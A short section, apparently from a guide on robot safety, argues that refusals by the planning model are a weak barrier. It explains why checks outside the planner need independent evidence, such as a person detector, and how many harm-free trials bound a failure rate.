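**7. Adding and testing a check outside the planner.** Popular AI argues that a model's refusals are a weak safety barrier and that the machine itself needs limits. For example, ordinary code could block the handover of a sharp object unless the recipient's age field says "adult". This would block the handover when the age is unknown or omitted, but not when the field wrongly says "adult", because the code reads the same false text as the planner. Catching that error requires evidence from a separate source, such as a person detector that can stop the arm directly.

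A safety test needs enough trials to support its claim. If a robot causes no harm in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A robot that completes 100 runs without harm could therefore still have a failure rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without harm, and the result applies only to scenes like those in the test.
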